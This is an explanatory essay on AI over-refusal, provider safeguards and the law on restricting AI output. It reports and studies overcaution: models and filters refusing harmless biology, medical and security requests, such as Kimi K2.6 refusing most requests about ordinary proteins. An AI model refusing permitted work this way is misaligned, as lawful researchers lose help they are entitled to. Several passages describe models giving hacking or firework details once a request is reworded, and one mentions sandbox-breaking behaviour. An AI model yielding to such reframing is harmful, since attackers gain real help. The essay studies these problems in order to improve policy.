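To measure over-refusal, researchers write harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many a model declines. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest, which has 250 such requests, as the first test set made for this purpose. One request asks how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a computer program. A later set, OR-Bench, has 80,000 requests. OR-Bench tested 32 models and found that the safer ones also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

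Current models do well on older tests of over-refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found these tests "close to saturated", meaning that the models now pass nearly all of them. Models also rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which covered nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These figures count only outright refusals, so they miss answers that were too cautious to be useful.

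Biologists fare much worse. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence put 141 requests for help with protein design to 19 models. The requests came in sets of three with similar wording. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a target, which is an ordinary human protein in one version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in another, and a bacterial toxin in the third. All three are plausible research, since a protein that binds to a toxin may help to detect or neutralise it. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95% across the models. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, had the highest rate. It must have refused more than 80% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, even if it refused every request in the two riskier categories.

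A low refusal rate can mean that a model answers requests it should refuse. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any model ought to refuse, and three of the models refused only one attempt in 75. A more informative measure is the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting the riskier requests, so it had probably become stricter with harmless ones.

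In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Better models can ease this trade-off. Anthropic reports that the stronger Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of wrongly refusing requests of any recent model in general tests.

### Anthropic's filters in 2026

Filters can block far more than the model itself would refuse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filter blocked almost all biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms, but preferred them to delaying the model for weeks or months while it built a better filter. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter, which cut biology blocks by about 85%.

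Cybersecurity blocks fell by around 60% with the next version, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, partly because the company had decided to let people use the model to find software flaws. In early tests of Fable 5.2, biology blocks fell by another 40% and cybersecurity blocks by another 60%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

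Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of how broad the original filters were. For every 100 blocks at launch, about 9 would remain in biology (100 × 0.15 × 0.6) and about 16 in cybersecurity. These estimates are loose because Anthropic measured at different times and on different products. But Anthropic says the newer filters still protect against real threats. If so, most of the original blocks fell on people who posed little danger.

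Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. In its own apps, a block disrupted users less than a flat refusal would have, because an older or weaker Claude model answered instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that developers who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface got no answer unless they set up a replacement. Even in the apps, the switch could confuse people. Anthropic's coding tool noted it only in a separate log entry, so independent researchers testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

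AI researchers had a stronger complaint, because Anthropic had restricted some work on developing advanced AI models without showing users when the restriction applied. After protests, it made the restriction visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff." Blocked users can also switch providers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If they move to a provider with weaker safeguards, Anthropic loses customers without protecting anyone.

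### Limiting the detail of an answer

In 2025 OpenAI tried to reduce over-refusal by changing what it trains a model to judge. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request about igniting a firework mixture from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a blunter request asked for the same details. Training a model to guess intent from wording favours criminals who can make their requests sound legitimate.

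OpenAI had trained o3 either to comply with a request or to refuse it. It trained GPT-5 by scoring its answers instead. Each answer received a safety score, from 0 for a serious breach of OpenAI's rules to 1 for full compliance with them, and a helpfulness score, also from 0 to 1. The model's reward was the two scores multiplied together.

Suppose complete instructions for something dangerous score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation. OpenAI also changed the rules behind the safety score, which used to bar anything that looked too much like advice for wrongdoing and now bar answers that would make a harmful act materially easier. A crime novelist can therefore get a broad account of how car thieves work.

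OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 real ChatGPT requests about sensitive subjects. GPT-5, which used the method, gave safe answers to dual-use requests 9 percentage points more often than o3, which did not. GPT-5 was also stronger in other ways, so Yuan and colleagues trained two more models that differed only in the safety method. The one trained with the new method was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest. On 620 requests related to biological risks, it was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. On 2,000 requests about illegal activity, human reviewers found it more helpful 53% of the time and the other model more helpful 30% of the time.

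The gains for lawful users are smaller than these results suggest. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose only slightly on benign and dual-use requests. It rose by more than a point on malicious requests, where a refusal with safety advice scores higher than a bare refusal. Some professionals may get less help than before. GPT-5 refused to give the firework details in the engineering version too, and referred people planning a professional display to the manufacturer, so a licensed technician would have got more from o3.

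### Judging hacking requests by their content

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in hacking requests. Three leading models refused to collect files that might contain passwords and then delete the activity logs. All three agreed when the same request had a different introduction. Linder and colleagues propose ignoring what users say about their purpose and rating the request itself on five points:

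- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would contain
- how much it could help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

A ban on hacking as a topic would block both routine security work and attacks, while a developer could allow the first and refuse the second. For example, scanning private code for common flaws is routine for defenders and contributes little to an attack. If the model also wrote an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, it would be doing the main technical work of an attack. If it then found targets online and ran the exploit against them, it would be doing nearly all of the work.

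A cautious developer might allow only low-risk requests with at least a moderate benefit to defenders. A more permissive one could set different limits using all five ratings. Either would need an automatic way to rate requests, which Linder and colleagues don't provide. Their experts rated requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, for example about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. The framework also considers each request separately, so an attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless.

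Ignoring users' stated intent makes the system harder to fool, but rating a request cannot establish whether the user has permission for the activity involved.

### The PHP flaws

PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, needed emergency fixes in October 2026 for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. An attacker running the same kind of audit might have found them first.

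Word of the flaws leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes came out, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation.

A ban on using AI to look for flaws would have left these two for someone else to find, perhaps by using an open-weight model in violation of the ban. But once a flaw is public, AI can also help attackers exploit it before website owners install the fix. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a published Windows flaw.

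Anthropic now has different rules for finding software flaws and for exploiting them. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 can search source code, the human-readable form of a program, for flaws for any user. Both block such searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic says attackers use more often. Fable also blocks requests to write exploits. PHP's source code is public, so these rules would permit an audit like the one in October. A researcher who wanted to write an exploit to prove that a flaw was serious would need vetted access.

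### Who gets trusted access?

Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", so security testers depend heavily on passing a provider's vetting.

Some people lose little by using a weaker model. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, or about 150 fewer flaws. The filters are a bigger obstacle for anyone who can't pass the vetting.

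Access restrictions can exclude lawful users because of their nationality. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations while it arranged wider access with the US government, so hospitals and power companies elsewhere had to wait, even though criminals attack them too. Freelance testers can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, which is only for organisations. Students may have no professional record to show when they apply for access.

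Biologists have a separate programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program. In August, before the programme was widely available, Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not "yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". A blocked biologist could still ask Opus 5, but without the abilities that made the newer model attractive.

Neither programme is designed for journalists or novelists. A novelist usually needs only a general account, because a fictional break-in doesn't have to work. A reporter checking whether criminal software works as its seller claims may need technical detail, but has no security team or laboratory to vouch for the request. Nobody seems to have counted refusals to either group as carefully as Weidener and colleagues did for biology.

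Users who do get access give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer monitoring in exchange for models without filters.

Providers can avoid some of these problems by sharing a model's findings without giving people the model. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the verification programme can also have Mythos 5.2 check their code through the Claude Security product. This approach suits small projects that lack the staff to audit their own code, but it doesn't help a tester whose job is to attack a live system.

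### Laws against hacking tools

Criminal law can be over-broad too, especially when it punishes preparation. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime calls for countries to criminalise making or supplying tools for computer crime. Germany did so in 2007 with section 202c of its criminal code, which applies to anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. But security testers and intruders use many of the same programs, and it was unclear how a court would decide a program's purpose.

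Some researchers withdrew their work. Stefan Esser, who had published a series of PHP flaws earlier that year, removed the exploits that demonstrated them. The developer of KisMAC, a tool for testing wireless networks, stopped work on it in Germany. The magazine TecChannel tested the law by filing a criminal complaint against the government's information security agency, which had pointed the public to a password cracker, but prosecutors declined to pursue the complaint.

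In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered complaints from the head of a security company, a university lecturer and a computer user. It declined to hear the complaints in full because it concluded that the section didn't threaten what the three were doing. The court held that the section covers a program only if someone developed or altered it in order to commit these crimes and that aim shows outwardly, for example in the program's design or advertising. A program that is merely suitable for crime isn't covered. The court added that testers who obtain real malicious software for authorised work lack the intent to prepare a crime. The law was therefore much narrower than many people had feared, but researchers didn't know that for nearly two years.

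Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, punishes people who make or supply a tool intending that someone use it for computer crime. It also punishes people who supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" that way. The second offence worries security researchers, because anyone who publishes a popular testing tool can expect some criminals to download it. Guidance for prosecutors reduces this risk by having them consider whether the tool has widespread legitimate uses and whether its maker designed it solely for crime.

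Prosecutors have used the British offence to convict people who were clearly helping criminals. Adam Mudd, who as a teenager built a service that customers used for more than 1.7 million denial-of-service attacks, received a two-year sentence in 2017 for supplying it and for other crimes. But in 2020 the CyberUp Campaign, which wants the Computer Misuse Act reformed, and the trade body techUK reported that 80% of the security professionals they surveyed had worried about breaking the law in their work. The survey covered the whole Act rather than this offence alone, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

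Laws against hacking itself can also apply to people who mean no harm. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in a company's software to open its database. He had discovered that the data of about 700,000 customers was exposed, and the public learned of it because he reported it.

A law against possessing an AI model without safeguards would raise similar problems, because security researchers use such models too. The law would cover those researchers if the offence depended on what the model could do. Requiring intent to commit a crime would mostly exclude them, but prosecutors would also have to prove that intent.

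### What do people stop reading?

Chilling effects are difficult to measure because a question that someone decides not to ask leaves no record. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied them indirectly in *Chilling Effects* (2016), using Wikipedia traffic. He compared monthly views of 48 terrorism-related articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He chose the articles using keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security had listed for monitoring social media, and his data covered 32 months.

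Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Penney found no similar drop in comparison groups of other articles. This suggests that many people avoided lawful reading because they feared being watched.

Critics object that the data left out visits from mobile phones while readers were moving from computers to phones. That shift could help explain the long decline, though it explains a sudden drop less well. Another weakness is that the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had drawn attention to terrorism, so interest might have faded by the summer anyway. Comparison articles on other subjects can't fully rule that out.

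Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get somebody into trouble with the government, and compared searches before and after June 2013. Searches for the riskier terms fell by a few percent. A general change in internet use is less likely to distort this result because the method compares many terms with one another, so the smaller estimate is probably the safer one to use.

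Writers report a similar effect. PEN, a writers' association, surveyed 520 American writers in 2013, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Again, writers who cared most about surveillance may have been the most likely to respond.

### The privacy cost of chat records

Punishing AI misuse often depends on records of what people asked, so it can discourage lawful questions even if the police never charge an innocent person. All Fable 5 users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. SC Media reported that this included business customers, and quoted a warning that organisations in regulated industries should check whether they could legally agree.

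Anthropic later let eligible business customers use Fable without such retention. It also announced a system in which businesses keep the records in cloud storage they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects a company's secrets but makes Anthropic less able to spot misuse or help the police. The system is for businesses, so it doesn't help individuals who are worried about asking sensitive questions.

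The filter in the earlier example wrongly blocked about 10,000 of a million lawful requests. Suppose that 50,000 of the million concern subjects that people think could get them into trouble. If logging deters 4% of those, in line with the Google study, 2,000 lawful questions go unasked. If it deters 25%, closer to Penney's result, the number is 12,500. Logging could therefore suppress much less lawful use than the filter, or slightly more. This comparison is rough because the 50,000 figure is invented and the studies measured searching and reading, not conversations with a chatbot.

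The effect on chatbot use could be larger, because people often describe their health, work or family in their own words. It could also be smaller, because Snowden revealed a secret government programme, while a chatbot provider can publish its rules and require a warrant before giving police a suspect's conversations.

Relying on restrictions doesn't avoid this problem, since a filter has to read messages and providers may keep them to improve the filter or find people who evade it. But over-refusal is easier to correct than self-censorship. Fable's users could see many of the blocks and complain, and Anthropic could measure the drop in blocks after each revision. A provider can't tell how many people avoided asking about an extremist group or an embarrassing illness because they feared the record.

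## May a government restrict what an AI model tells people?

A court might strike down a restriction on a model's answers even if it would prevent serious harm and block very little lawful use. In the United States, the main obstacle is the First Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". American courts allow some limits on dangerous speech, but most of the relevant cases are older than chatbots and concern speeches, magazines and books that might help someone commit a crime.

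### Information that helps criminals

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about revenge against the government. The Court held that a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. For example, a speaker may tell a crowd that violent revolution is a good idea but may not urge them to set fire to the building across the street.

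This rule suits speeches better than instructions. Imminence matters for speeches because people in an angry crowd may act before anyone can talk them out of it. Someone who reads a bomb recipe is usually planning ahead. Eugene Volokh points out in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) that the recipe is as dangerous months before the bombing as the day before.

When Volokh wrote, the Supreme Court had never set a rule for information that makes crimes easier to commit, and lower courts disagreed. Several federal appeals courts had held that the First Amendment doesn't protect people who intentionally explain how to evade taxes, make drugs or carry out a contract killing. But in two other cases, one of those courts had applied *Brandenburg* to advice on evading taxes and running a gang, and protected it because it wasn't likely to cause imminent crime.

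In 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled. Volokh doubts that the article was very dangerous, because a country with the industry to build a hydrogen bomb probably also had scientists who could work out the design.

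The link to harm was much clearer with *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 a hired killer followed many of its instructions when he murdered two women and a child in Maryland, and the victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Press. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the First Amendment didn't bar the lawsuit. The Free Speech Center's *Hit Man Manual* explains that the court distinguished between teaching in the abstract that violence is justified and preparing people to carry it out. Paladin had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended to help criminals, so the ruling settles little about publishers without that intent.

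According to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, Paladin's insurer decided not to risk a jury trial. Paladin withdrew the book, but a few years later Volokh found the full text with a simple Google search.

A 1999 federal law on bomb-making, section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, makes intent or knowledge part of the crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the law covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction. It is a crime to teach people how to make them, or to distribute the information, intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person knowing that the person plans such a crime. A chemistry teacher who explains explosives to a class without that intent or knowledge commits no offence under this law, even though a student might someday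 misuse the lesson.

The bill took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concerns about free speech. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Justice Department had already found that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available.

### Why does intent matter?

Under section 842(p), whether sharing a page of bomb-making instructions is a crime depends on what the person sharing it intends or knows. A rule about a model's answers can't make that distinction, because it applies to everyone who asks. The developer isn't trying to help bombers and usually knows nothing about the person asking. When the Palm Springs bomber asked an AI chat application about ammonium nitrate, for example, the company behind it would have broken section 842(p) only if it intended a violent crime or knew that he was planning one. A law requiring models to refuse all such questions would go well beyond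 the existing crime. It would also deny chemistry students information that libraries may lawfully lend.

The Supreme Court has been wary of punishing people who pass on material without knowing what is in it. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it threw out the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that applied even to sellers who didn't know a book was obscene. The Court reasoned that under such a law, booksellers would stock only what they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books. AI developers can't inspect each answer before it goes out, so strict penalties for bad answers would push them to make their models refuse too often.

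In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment doesn't protect speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act. That rule covers a friend who deliberately talks a burglar through a break-in, but it leaves open what the government may do about someone who publishes the same advice for everybody.

Volokh thinks intent is a poor test for information published to everyone. Purpose is hard to prove, and a jury may guess wrong about an author with unpopular views. The test also misses much of the dangerous material. People who copied *Hit Man* onto their websites to protest against censorship didn't intend to help murderers, but a murderer could use their copies as easily as the original. Volokh would instead let the government restrict information that substantially helps criminals in these situations:

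- The speaker tells a few people and knows that they are likely to use it for a crime.
- The information has virtually no lawful use, as with other people's passwords or social security numbers.
- The information could help cause extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

He is confident about the exception for known criminals and more tentative about the others.

Chatbots partly fit the exception for known criminals. An answer goes to a single person, who may have just said what they want it for. A law could require a model to stop helping with explosives once the user has announced a plan to kill someone, and it would burden few innocent people other than novelists. But unlike a human accomplice who hears the plan, the provider's staff may not know about it unless their software flags the conversation.

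The exception for extraordinary harm gives much firmer support to information restrictions. It would let the government bar instructions for making a biological weapon even when the person publishing them means well. Volokh wouldn't ask courts to estimate the chance of an attack, because that is so hard to do. He accepts that useful science would suffer. In 2001, for instance, researchers published details of how to make a mousepox virus that could resist a vaccine. The paper warned governments about a real threat, but it may also have helped anyone who wanted to do the same to smallpox.

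Volokh would limit this exception to harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. Otherwise, he expects courts to extend it. A court that allowed a ban on bomb-making information would find it hard to reject a ban on drug-making information, and then on advice about breaking into computers or evading taxes. Under his test, people could still publish most hacking advice and ordinary bomb recipes. Volokh acknowledges that this might lead to a few extra murders, but he accepts that risk as part of protecting free speech.

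### Is a model's answer speech?

These arguments matter only if the First Amendment applies to a model's answers. A model has no constitutional rights, so any right has to belong to a person.

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Lemley, Henderson and Volokh, 2023) relies mainly on the rights of the model's users. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) sets out the argument in more detail. Users have a right to receive information and a right to use tools that help them speak, just as they may record a police officer in public. The Supreme Court has protected readers even when the author had no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. A ban on Aristotle would likewise violate the rights of living readers, even though dead authors have no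 rights.

Developers may have speech rights of their own. EFF, a digital rights group, gives the example of a company that has people reward a model for agreeing with the scientific consensus on climate change, or for denying it. In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) compares such choices to a newspaper editor's. This argument is weaker than the one about readers, because developers don't foresee most of a model's answers. It applies better to a deliberate political slant than to a poison recipe that the developer tried to train the model not to give.

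In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, rejects both arguments for full protection. Salib argues that when ChatGPT answers a question, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer hasn't thought of the answer and may disagree with it, much as parents may disagree with what their child says. The answer isn't the user's speech either, because the user wanted something new. Salib worries that strong protection would endanger safety laws, because regulators have to judge a model by what it produces. Nobody understands a model's parameters well enough to certify its safety from them.

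EFF warns that if chatbots had no First Amendment protection, the government could ban any that criticised it. Salib's fallback position reduces this danger. Even if the answers aren't protected speech, people learn from them and use them to write, and the First Amendment gives some protection to listening and to tools for speaking. The dispute is therefore largely about which test a court should apply.

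Under strict scrutiny, the government has to show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Courts normally use this test when a law restricts speech because of its content, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important, and the law mustn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts use that test for rules that don't depend on content, such as limits on loudspeakers at night. Sunstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, stresses the difference between restricting a subject and restricting a viewpoint. A ban on chatbots criticising the president would target a viewpoint and almost certainly fail.

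*Lamont* weighs against Salib's weaker test. The Chinese publisher had no First Amendment rights, and the law required recipients only to return a postcard to get their mail, but the Court still struck it down. *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) helps Salib more. American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist speak in person, but the Court let the government refuse him a visa. Barthold calls *Mandel* "a wash". The government has unusually broad power over who enters the country, so the case is probably a poor guide to whether it may restrict what people read at home.

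In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) also expects weaker protection for chatbots, arguing that they respond to individual users and aren't public squares like social media. But he advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions and instead require accounts, age checks and parental controls, so that regulation doesn't depend on courts deciding that chatbots deserve little protection.

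In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, and she refused in May 2025. She let the company invoke its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that lets AI decide which posts to remove is still making an expressive choice.

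The case later settled. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) says the court put off the question, and thinks many chatbot answers are protected speech. Other judges will probably have to decide whether they are. In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an August article for FIRE, Tone (2026) cites a tracker with nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

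Tone would protect a model's words much more than its actions. If an AI agent breaks into a computer, the First Amendment may not block ordinary legal claims over the damage. Restrictions on hacking agents should therefore face fewer constitutional problems than restrictions on hacking advice, even though the same model may power the agents and give the advice.

### Are code and model weights speech?

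A government might try to avoid the dispute about answers by regulating the model itself, meaning its weights (parameters) and the code that trains and runs it. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s US export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, so Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained his speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The ruling stopped counting as precedent when the court agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

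*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts should also consider what the code does.

In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the lawsuits that AI regulation might provoke, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms, but nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one, and the weights serve as instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher acknowledge the possible reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts may be impossible to separate. A government that banned a set of weights because of the answers they generate would also have trouble arguing that the ban was unrelated to content.

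Courts can uphold a restriction even when they accept that code is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The court applied a test like intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher still advise legislators to assume that courts will protect AI models strongly. Scher gives this advice despite working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

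### A ban on weapon instructions

If Congress barred AI models from giving anyone instructions for making a weapon, the ban would depend on the content of an answer, so a court that treated the answer as protected speech would apply strict scrutiny. The government could easily show a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court called combating terrorism "an urgent objective of the highest order". The Court let Congress stop an American group from training designated terrorist organisations, even in how to resolve disputes peacefully.

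Narrow tailoring is the harder requirement to meet. A ban on instructions for making "a weapon" would cover hunting ammunition, kitchen knives and a museum's account of the first atomic bomb. A court could strike down the whole law as overbroad if the law prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the speech it could validly prohibit. Even someone whose own speech is unprotected can challenge a law as overbroad because of its effect on other people.

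A ban on detailed steps for making listed pathogens and nerve agents would have a much better chance in court. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court requires tailoring to be narrow, not perfect. Pathogens fit Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm well, but nerve agents fit it less well because he has in mind tens of thousands of deaths, and the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. The government couldn't count on his exception for nerve agents, but it might still win under strict scrutiny.

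Salib thinks such a narrow law would prevent too little harm, because users can often trick a model into ignoring its safety training. He suggests that the law might apply even when a model explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, since such an answer is a sign that users could get something worse out of it. Strict scrutiny is meant to prevent laws this broad. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking models about rat poison only in tests before release, without penalising answers to real users.

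The government would also have to explain why the law covered chatbots but not libraries. It could cite uplift trials in which novices made large gains on biology questions, which suggest that a restriction would take away some real help. A challenger could cite the laboratory results in reply.

### A licence to release a model

A law could instead require developers to get a licence before they release a powerful model. This raises the problem of prior restraint, stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint. In 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication had to threaten "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" before a court could block it. Mark and Scher think a law classifying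 AI research as secret would have to meet that standard, and that speculative risks might not be enough.

They consider a licence easier to defend, because courts have allowed some licensing of speech with procedural safeguards. Many of the safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The agency needs clear standards and has to decide promptly. The applicant must be able to go to court, where the government has to justify a refusal. A rule that let an agency reject any model it considered "unsafe" would probably be too vague, and one based on specified tests would be legally safer.

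The last safeguard is hard to reconcile with what many supporters of licensing want. Mark and Scher describe a system in which developers must show that a model is safe before releasing it, much as drug companies must for a new drug. Under *Freedman*, the government would have to prove that it should keep the model off the market. When there is little evidence about a new model, who bears the burden of proof could decide the case.

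The safeguards might not apply if a court found the licence content-neutral, which would depend partly on the grounds on which the agency could refuse one. A rule allowing refusal because a model can break into computers by itself would concern what the model does, whereas a rule allowing refusal because it answers questions about nerve agents would look like a restriction on content.

Mark and Scher also compare releasing a dangerous open-weight model to the support for terrorists in *Holder*. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the group in *Holder* wanted to work directly with named terrorist organisations, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently. A developer that publishes weights for everyone isn't coordinating with terrorists, even if some of them download the model.

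Agency authority may be a bigger legal obstacle to licensing than free speech. Mark and Scher find that no federal agency has clear power to license AI models, so Congress would have to grant it. The usual procedure for a major rule could then take roughly seven to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule: up to 90 days for a first White House review, 30 to 60 days for public comments and up to 90 more for a final review. The rule's tests might be out of date by then, although Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps.

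### A ban on political deepfakes

California tried to ban deceptive AI-generated election material in 2024, after Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. The law, AB 2839, let people sue anyone who knowingly distributed certain deceptive images, audio or video of candidates in the months around an election. It allowed parody only with a label, and Kohls argued that a label of the required size would fill his screen.

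He sued the state in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 struck it down under the First Amendment. The judge also struck down a companion law that required large online platforms to remove or label such material, because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

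AB 2839, a use-based law, applied to people who distributed deceptive material and did not restrict image generators, but it still failed. Punishing misuse is therefore not automatically safer under the Constitution than restricting a model. It matters more whether the misuse is speech that the First Amendment protects, and political lies are often protected. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, partly because other people could expose the lie by telling the truth.

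A law that made image generators refuse all realistic pictures of candidates would be harder still to defend. It would stop satire along with deception, before anyone had tried to mislead a voter. FIRE argues that existing laws on defamation, fraud and forgery already deal with deception that causes real harm. Those laws are slow, though, and a candidate who wins a defamation case a year after losing an election gets little benefit from it. (Sexual images of real people raise different issues, since they can hurt the person shown even when nobody is fooled.)

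### Information offences in Britain and Europe

European governments have more room to restrict information than the US government does. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as national security and preventing crime. Courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate to its purpose. A narrow duty to block instructions for making nerve agents would probably pass that test more easily than it would pass strict scrutiny in the US.

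Intent still matters in much of Europe. A 2017 EU directive requires most member states to punish people who receive training for terrorism, which can include teaching themselves from online material, but only if they intend to commit or contribute to a terrorist offence. That year, France's Constitutional Council twice struck down an offence of habitually visiting terrorist websites, objecting that it could punish people who did not intend to commit terrorism.

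Britain goes further by making it an offence, under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, to collect or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing it online, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned an attack, so they can use the law when someone has a bomb manual on their phone but there is no evidence of a plot.

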